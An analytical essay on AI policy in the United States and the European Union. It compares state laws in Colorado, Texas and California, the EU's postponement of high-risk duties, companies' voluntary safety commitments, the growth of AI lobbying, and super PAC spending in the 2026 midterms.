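In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on 7 December, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be able to block preemption they dislike. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict. This deadlock favors the states, because existing state laws stay in force until supporters of preemption pass a law.

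### The case for one national rule

A company that sells the same AI system in every state may have to track different definitions, deadlines and forms. A large developer can pay lawyers to do this, but a company with ten employees may avoid some states or delay its product. Trump and his supporters add that these delays could help China. According to Fortune (2026), he considered differing state rules too risky for an industry that is spending trillions of dollars and driving the economy.

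Estimates of the cost are much less convincing than the general point. S&P Global cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. That is $60 billion a year, more than half of the government's annual spending on information technology. Cheaper AI purchases can't plausibly account for most of it, so the estimate must depend heavily on how much state laws would slow economic growth. Nobody can know that for laws that states haven't written yet. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out the harm that those laws might have prevented.

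The number of state bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, because few of the resulting laws put specific duties on them. The burden also depends on how much the rules differ. For example, California generally gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A developer can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. The burden would be much greater if one state required a model to do something that another state banned.

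Companies can avoid some of this cost by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, but that state then effectively sets national policy. This is the best argument for federal law, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of compliance costs. Catastrophic risks strengthen the argument, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers people in every state, and federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that a state attorney general doesn't have.

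### The case for leaving states free

States can try different rules and learn from one another. After Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination ran into trouble, other states mostly chose narrower laws or disclosure requirements. People disagree about whether this shift was a sensible correction or a victory for lobbyists. But if Colorado's law was a mistake, a similar federal law would have imposed it on the whole country, and Congress could have taken much longer to fix it.

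State experiments are less useful when their effects cross borders. A rule on how Colorado's employers use hiring software mostly affects people in Colorado, and other states can watch the results. But everyone who uses the largest models is affected by a rule on training them, so no state is left unaffected for comparison. This partly supports the line that Obernolte and Trahan drew in June between developing a model and using it. That line is hard to apply, though, because a company can often prevent harm in use only by changing how it develops the model.

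The strongest objection to the 2025 moratorium was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with, and its record on AI gave little reason to expect a replacement soon. The House voted two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and the moratorium would have lasted until 2035. Supporters could reply that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules without states making the task harder.

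But a moratorium might make a federal law less likely. Large AI companies want relief from differing state rules, and many would accept some federal duties in exchange. If Congress granted that relief first, they would have less reason to accept those duties. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act combined relief with duties, and even Trahan's floor would give companies a common starting point. A short time limit, such as the draft's three years, also helps because companies that want preemption to continue must return to Congress.

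### Why support for preemption can mean opposite things

A politician who supports preemption may want no AI rules, or may want strict ones that apply to everybody. The effect of the policy also differs between states. Suppose one state has rules with a stringency of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, another state has none, and Congress is considering a federal rule of 3. The results would be:

| Federal policy | Strict state | State without rules |
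| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 6 | 0 |
| Moratorium without federal rules | 0 | 0 |
| Federal rule of 3 as a ceiling | 3 | 3 |
| Federal rule of 3 as a floor | 6 | 3 |

The ceiling loosens the rules in California and tightens them in Missouri, which has no AI laws, so a Californian legislator could reasonably call it deregulation while one from Missouri calls it regulation. Only the moratorium and the floor have a clear direction in this example. The last column would also change if companies already follow California's rules nationwide, because a weak federal ceiling could then reduce protection even in states that never passed a law.

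A researcher classifying a preemption proposal therefore needs to record both the state duties it would remove and the federal duties it would add. Cruz, Blackburn and Obernolte could all accept the description "one national standard", although Cruz's 2025 plan contained no new duties for developers and Blackburn's bill would let injured people sue them. The poll questions about moratoriums and national rules were ambiguous in the same way.

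Floor preemption would be harder to apply than it sounds. A state might require audits from more companies than Congress does but make the audits less thorough, and someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall. If courts decided, a company could challenge each state law separately, and states might wait years to learn which of their laws survived.

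## What happened to AI rules after they were announced

Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by AI systems was the first broad AI law in any American state, but legislators replaced it before it took effect, so no company had to obey it. A count of laws enacted in 2024 would still include it. To find out whether companies' duties changed, researchers have to follow each rule from announcement to enforcement.

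### Colorado: from preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's AI act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or heavily influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" that use them would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2024) pointed out that the act applied whether or not the discrimination was intentional. For example, a careless employer could be liable for using hiring software that unlawfully put older applicants at a disadvantage, even if nobody there wanted to exclude them.

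The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists steps for taking reasonable care, and courts would presume that a company that followed them had done so. A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact, and check every year that the system wasn't discriminating. The deployer also had to tell people about the system's role in a decision, let them correct wrong data, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

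Polis warned legislators in a letter that the act might hurt the state's technology industry, but he was comfortable signing it because the duties wouldn't start until 1 February 2026. Almost immediately, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, signed another letter promising to revise the act, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

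Legislators took two years to agree on the changes. An attempt in the 2025 regular session failed, and they tried again that August in a special session that Polis had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. They seemed to have a deal with consumer advocates and technology companies on a Sunday night, but it collapsed by Monday morning, and they settled for delaying the start date to 30 June 2026.

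The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the delay passed 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate. Democrats cast 15 of the 17 "no" votes. Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the bill before it became a simple postponement, accused large technology companies of refusing any liability. A researcher who treated every vote against an AI bill as a vote against regulation would therefore wrongly count these Democrats as opponents of regulation.

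#### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. Companies would have to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems affected racial and other groups, and the act exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

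The Justice Department (2026) described this as forcing ideology into AI products. The concern behind the legal claim seems to be that a company can even out results between groups only by considering race or sex. That argument would reach far beyond AI, because federal employment law has restricted practices with an unjustified unequal effect since the 1970s. The court hasn't ruled on it.

Weiser agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The order also covers any replacement that legislators passed in that session. xAI doesn't have to file its request until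 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. They had wanted to change the act for almost two years before xAI sued, so the suit can't be the only reason for the rewrite, though it may have sped it up. The framework came from a working group that Polis had set up with technology, business, labor and legal leaders, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

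#### The duties before and after

The table compares the 2024 act with its replacement, using the legislature's summaries and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them |
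| Risk program, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavorable decision | Correction of wrong data; appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correction of wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
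| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Suppose a bank's software gives a woman a low score and the bank refuses her a loan. Under the new law, she can learn that AI influenced the decision, correct a wrong income figure and ask for a review by a trained employee who can overrule the software. She can't demand that the bank correct the score itself. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer. But it doesn't require the bank to check whether the software scores women lower in general, which a single applicant can hardly discover alone.

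The weaker bill was much more popular with legislators. The final votes on the 2024 act were 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate, while the replacement passed 57–6 and 34–1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A leader of the Colorado Technology Association called the replacement "more workable" (The Sum & Substance, *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*). Rodriguez said "Everybody lost and everybody won" and that the protections weren't as strong as he would have liked (Axios, *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor*, 2026).

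The new duties start on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on the details by then. His office published a draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

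But the court order could leave the law unenforced for its first weeks or months. If the state adopted its rules on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file. Even if the judge ruled the same day, violations before 12 February would escape enforcement, and courts rarely rule that quickly.

Weiser's office also told companies that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wasn't satisfied, because such a statement doesn't bind the office later. On the Chamber's behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, and complained that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

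### Texas: from effects to intent

Texas legislators narrowed their AI law before passing it. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill similar to Colorado's act. The bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to write impact assessments. Business groups objected, and in March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much narrower bill. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

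The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, violate constitutional rights, or encourage self-harm or crime. An unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Public agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and they can't use AI to give citizens social scores.

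The difference between Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas law matters most for unintentional discrimination. Few employers want hiring software that rejects older people, but some may buy software that does so and never check. Colorado's act would have required them to check, while the Texas law mainly applies to employers who intend to discriminate. Much intentional discrimination was already illegal, with or without AI.

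Fines under the Texas law can reach $12,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed and $200,000 for one that it can't fix. The attorney general has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, so some enforcement may never appear in court records. The Texas law is weaker than Colorado's, which never applied, but companies have had to comply with it since January 2026.

### California: from safety duties to disclosure

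In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which follows some of their advice and focuses on transparency, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

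| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage |
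| Safety duties | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish information about new models; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

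SB 1047 would have given the state far more influence over a developer's decisions than SB 53 does. A developer couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it disclosed the danger. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor and show the attorney general the full audit report on request, according to LegiPlex's bill summary. SB 53 mostly leaves such decisions to the developer but requires it to explain its approach.

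The penalties differ just as much. For a model just above SB 1047's cost threshold, the highest penalty for a first violation would have been:

10% × $100 million = $10 million

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty ten times SB 53's maximum, and the amount would have grown with the cost of the model. But these large penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe $1 million for failing to publish a document, even if nobody gets hurt.

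Newsom's explanation for the veto doesn't fully match what he later signed. In 2024 he objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on an even smaller group, the developers with the highest revenue. The larger change was that it dropped the provisions that would have cost developers most: audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

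SB 53 is still a real increase in regulation compared with the law in 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations. For example, large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

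There is little public evidence yet on how well companies comply. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, but incident reports go to the emergency services office, which won't publish combined, anonymous information about them until 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so a year without a public case could mean good compliance, private warnings or a lack of attention.

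### The European Union: a later start for the hardest duties

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay some of the AI Act's duties. The Parliament and Council agreed, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the changes |
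| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | Same, with some new bans |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same |
| Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Mostly the same |
| European AI Office's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
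| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU has therefore kept the law but postponed the part meant to affect the most ordinary decisions. Examples of high-risk AI include software that analyzes CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Colorado's act covered several of the same uses. Companies avoided the duty to examine such systems for harm in advance, permanently in Colorado and for 16 months in the EU.

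The stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were behind schedule. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as suitable accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical details to European standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. Otherwise, a company might build a testing process in 2026 and have to rebuild it a year later.

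The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of the standards, with the new dates as final deadlines. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties could start before the standards are ready, or stay on hold after they are.

The changes loosened some rules and tightened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they widened the AI Office's enforcement role and made it easier for companies to process personal data to detect bias. The new bans cover AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the risk-based approach as intact.

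By December 2026, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models were binding, but most of the high-risk duties were not. ComplexDiscovery noted in the summer that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August. The office can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than California's $1 million. Because it couldn't fine model developers before that date, the lack of such fines in the first year doesn't show whether companies complied.

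### Promises that no law required

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

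In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems. They searched each company's own publications and gave one point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

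The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but had much less time than the others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower one fits their other figures. There were three indicators, three companies met two of them, and the remaining two companies apparently met one each:

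(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, which may be lower than actual compliance.

Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated images and audio, but several don't make models that produce either. Every company earned the point for reporting its model's capabilities, which it would do anyway to attract customers. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The White House could have made the effect easier to judge by asking for a progress report, but it created no system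 for checking whether companies kept their promises.

A second set of promises had a similar result. Twenty companies signed safety commitments linked to the 2024 Seoul summit and agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them hadn't published one, including all three Chinese signers.

The safety frameworks that AI companies have published are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural for such a young field. More seriously, many commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterward whether it had done it.

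SB 53 also makes this vagueness a legal problem, because a large developer can owe a penalty for not following its own framework. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause training when a model passes a specific test, which is easy to check. Unless the state insists on precise frameworks, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise as little as possible, and the law could weaken the voluntary promises it was meant to make binding.

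### Symbolic promises or necessary corrections?

These histories have two plausible explanations. Politicians may have announced strict rules to get credit for acting, scheduled the expensive parts for later, and removed those parts before any company had to pay. Or they may have passed ambitious rules in good faith, found that some parts didn't work, and fixed those.

Colorado offers the best evidence that a commitment was partly symbolic. The governor signed an act that he already wanted to change and that would not take effect for 20 months. The state also did little to prepare. Proskauer reports that Attorney General Weiser told the court in April 2026 that he didn't intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, although the act was due to take effect on 30 June. By contrast, his office published draft rules for the replacement act within three months of its signing.

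But Rodriguez and Titone don't fit this explanation well. They spent two years on the subject, and both wanted stronger protections than the state ended up with. They may have meant it but lost to opponents with more influence. Their case shows that legislators can have different motives, and that sincere sponsors can still produce a law that does nothing.

The case for seeing the changes as a correction rather than a retreat is stronger in the EU. The missing standards were a specific, verifiable problem, and legislators postponed the duties instead of repealing them. They also added new bans in the same package, which would have been unnecessary if they were only retreating. In Colorado, the technology association complained in 2024 that the requirements were vague and that the definition of AI could cover almost any software. The replacement law addresses this complaint by excluding tools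 such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers.

But that complaint can't justify everything Colorado's legislators removed. They could have narrowed the definitions and kept impact assessments for large companies, but they dropped the assessments for everyone. Many large companies already write similar assessments under European privacy law, so the duty was probably burdensome but feasible.

Better evidence on costs would help separate the explanations. The complaint that a rule is "unworkable" would be hard to believe if a typical employer had to spend $5,000 to assess a hiring system, but much more convincing if it had to spend $500,000. Independent researchers could collect these figures from companies that already do comparable assessments. They could also compare each deleted duty with the objections on record, to see whether legislators removed duties that nobody understood or ones that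 companies understood and disliked.

The most useful test of a stated reason for delay is what politicians do once the problem they cited is gone. If the EU's standards are ready in 2027 and the high-risk duties start that December, the delay will look like a correction. If the Commission asks for more time even though the standards are ready, the original explanation will be much less credible. Colorado faces a similar test sooner. Its legislators have now passed a law that industry leaders say they can accept, so it would be hard to blame another delay in 2027 on the old act's flaws.

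## Lobbying, public submissions and election spending

Companies and campaigners tend to spend more on influencing a government when they expect its decisions to affect them, so their spending is evidence of how much they think is at stake. It also costs them more than a speech costs a politician. But people also spend money to stop regulation, so a rising total doesn't show which way policy is going. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), AI lobbying income reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, and the preemption of state rules was a dominant subject that year.

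### Counting AI lobbyists

American lobbying firms, and organizations with their own lobbyists, must report their federal lobbying every quarter. They choose broad subjects, such as taxes or trade, from a fixed list and describe the details in a free-text field. The list has no entry for AI, so researchers search the free text. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, searches for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". For the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) also searched for data centers, autonomous vehicles and a few other terms. Even so, 90% of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

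| Year | Organizations, OpenSecrets | Organizations, Tanglis and O'Grady | Individual lobbyists, Tanglis and O'Grady | Share of all federal lobbyists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Just under 160 | Just over 300 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | – | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | – | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Over 1,000 | 3,570 | 26% |

The OpenSecrets figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The 2022 figure is calculated from ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, which gives 460 organizations for 2023 and an increase of over 190%. The full-year figure for 2024 was 41% higher than the 2023 figure. ABC News' lower 2024 count of 462 covers only part of the year, as does the Financial Times count of more than 500 organizations, which PYMNTS's *AI Regulations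 Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cited in July 2025.

The two columns of organizations don't form one series, because the wider search found about twice as many organizations in 2022 as the narrower one. The count of individual lobbyists is more useful because Tanglis and O'Grady applied the same method to every year. It was flat from 2020 to 2022, then grew by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Joel Richard, who leads a lobbying firm's technology practice, told Bloomberg Government that "the ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks", and the timing of the growth supports this.

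Lobbyists also took on more AI clients each. Tanglis and O'Grady counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found 1,672 in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. The average number of AI clients per lobbyist therefore rose:

2022: 1,672 ÷ 1,332 ≈ 1.3

2025: 6,110 ÷ 3,570 ≈ 1.7

Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairings, compared with 37% of witnesses at congressional AI hearings that year. Industry here includes many organizations other than AI developers. Software companies made up less than a third of the corporate pairings, and the organizations with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. A hospital group might want Medicare to pay for AI tools and have no view on safety tests for chatbots.

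### What the lobbying counts include and miss

A lobbyist who mentions AI once in one quarter counts as an AI lobbyist for the whole year, even if the rest of their work that year was on tariffs. Relabeling can also inflate the count. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes technology lobbyists who now call themselves AI lobbyists. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists grew by 2,238, while the number of all federal lobbyists grew by only 1,036, so many of the new AI lobbyists had probably been lobbying on other issues.

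The counts also miss much of the lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying for data centers may write only "energy infrastructure" in its report, and that some companies work through the technical meetings where energy regulators and grid operators set policy. A person who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying generally doesn't have to register. Federal reports also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, which passed most American AI laws in these years.

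The reports don't show whether a client supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each subject. A company that spent $1 million on lobbying and mentioned AI in its reports may have spent nearly all of it lobbying on taxes, so estimates of "AI lobbying spending" are even less certain than the counts of lobbyists.

### The AI super PACs

Election spending has a clearer direction because the main groups have said what they want. In 2026, most of it went through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

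Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democratic races and another for Republican ones.

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million to OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

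Public First's main funder is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money on the condition that none of it pay for election spending. But a restricted gift can free other donations for campaigns, and Koltai found that the nonprofit had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money went to the super PACs.

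Leading the Future's spending is also hard to follow because it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Transfers within a network can also be counted twice. When Koltai wrote, Leading the Future had paid out $52 million, including about $40 million to its own two arms, which then spent money on ads.

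*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. The $250 million cited in many headlines is mostly cryptocurrency money. Of the $79 million, $50.2 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. This split doesn't show that most of the money supported regulation, because both networks backed candidates from both parties and much of the Democratic total was spent on a contest between Democrats.

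That fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for advanced AI. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. The table shows spending on this and other races, using figures from White and from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

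| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Public First about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future over $8.1 million against | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November to Shomari Figures (D) |
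| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost in November to Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won in November |

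The South Carolina figure is a range because sources disagree. Stan gives $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election together.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. That's plausible, but the committees may also have wanted to save money for later fights or stay on good terms with whichever party won.

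### Reading wins and losses

A high win rate means little if a committee mostly backs safe candidates. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (56%).

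Losses are just as easy to misread as evidence of voters' views on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been choosing between the networks' positions on AI, one side's Republicans should have done better than the other's. A national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that more than half of the broadcast ads in House and Senate races up to June mentioned the president.

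The AI groups' own ads were often about other subjects too. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many didn't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The Gober ad mentioned technology investment that would help defeat China but did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but his win is little evidence that Texan Republicans want light regulation of AI.

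In New York, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores over immigration enforcement work by a former employer, the software company Palantir. Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat of the best-known candidate who supported AI regulation doesn't show that voters rejected it. The race is evidence that the side with more money can lose.

The networks' choice of ad subjects may be better evidence of how much voters care about AI than the election results are. ArcaMax carried a June report that both networks had largely avoided AI in their ads. Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid it, since its position is unpopular in polls. Public First's position is popular, but its consultants still often chose other subjects. They probably thought few people would change their vote because of AI, which fits the issue's low salience.

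Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, Stan reports. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers helped Democrats win. The best example is South Carolina, where Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Researchers could estimate the effect of this attack by comparing Graham's result with those of similar Republicans who faced no such attack. The ballot measures are easier to interpret, though campaigners probably got them onto ballots mainly where opposition was already strong.

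The spending could also affect policy without changing any election result. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future's campaign as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop a bill, whatever the reason for his defeat. The attack might also backfire, since Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The bills legislators introduce in 2027 will be better evidence of the effect on policy than the election results.

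### Public submissions to federal agencies

A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them before it issues a binding rule. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering ideas. Anyone can respond at little cost, so these consultations attract people who could not afford a lobbyist.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 consultations by ten agencies. It kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical comments from mass campaigns, and files without usable text. Businesses were the largest group in the final sample, with 709 comments (27%). But the two-page minimum alone had excluded 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. The sample is therefore useful for studying the detailed arguments that agencies receive, but not for estimating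 how many members of the public took part.

A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. In tests against comments that people had labeled, it found 81–90% of the citations, depending on their format. Tran and colleagues then compared groups while holding the length of the comment constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many:

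4.01 × 2.40 ≈ 9.6 sources

Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, government bodies 2.2 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Across all groups, 42% of research citations were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed.

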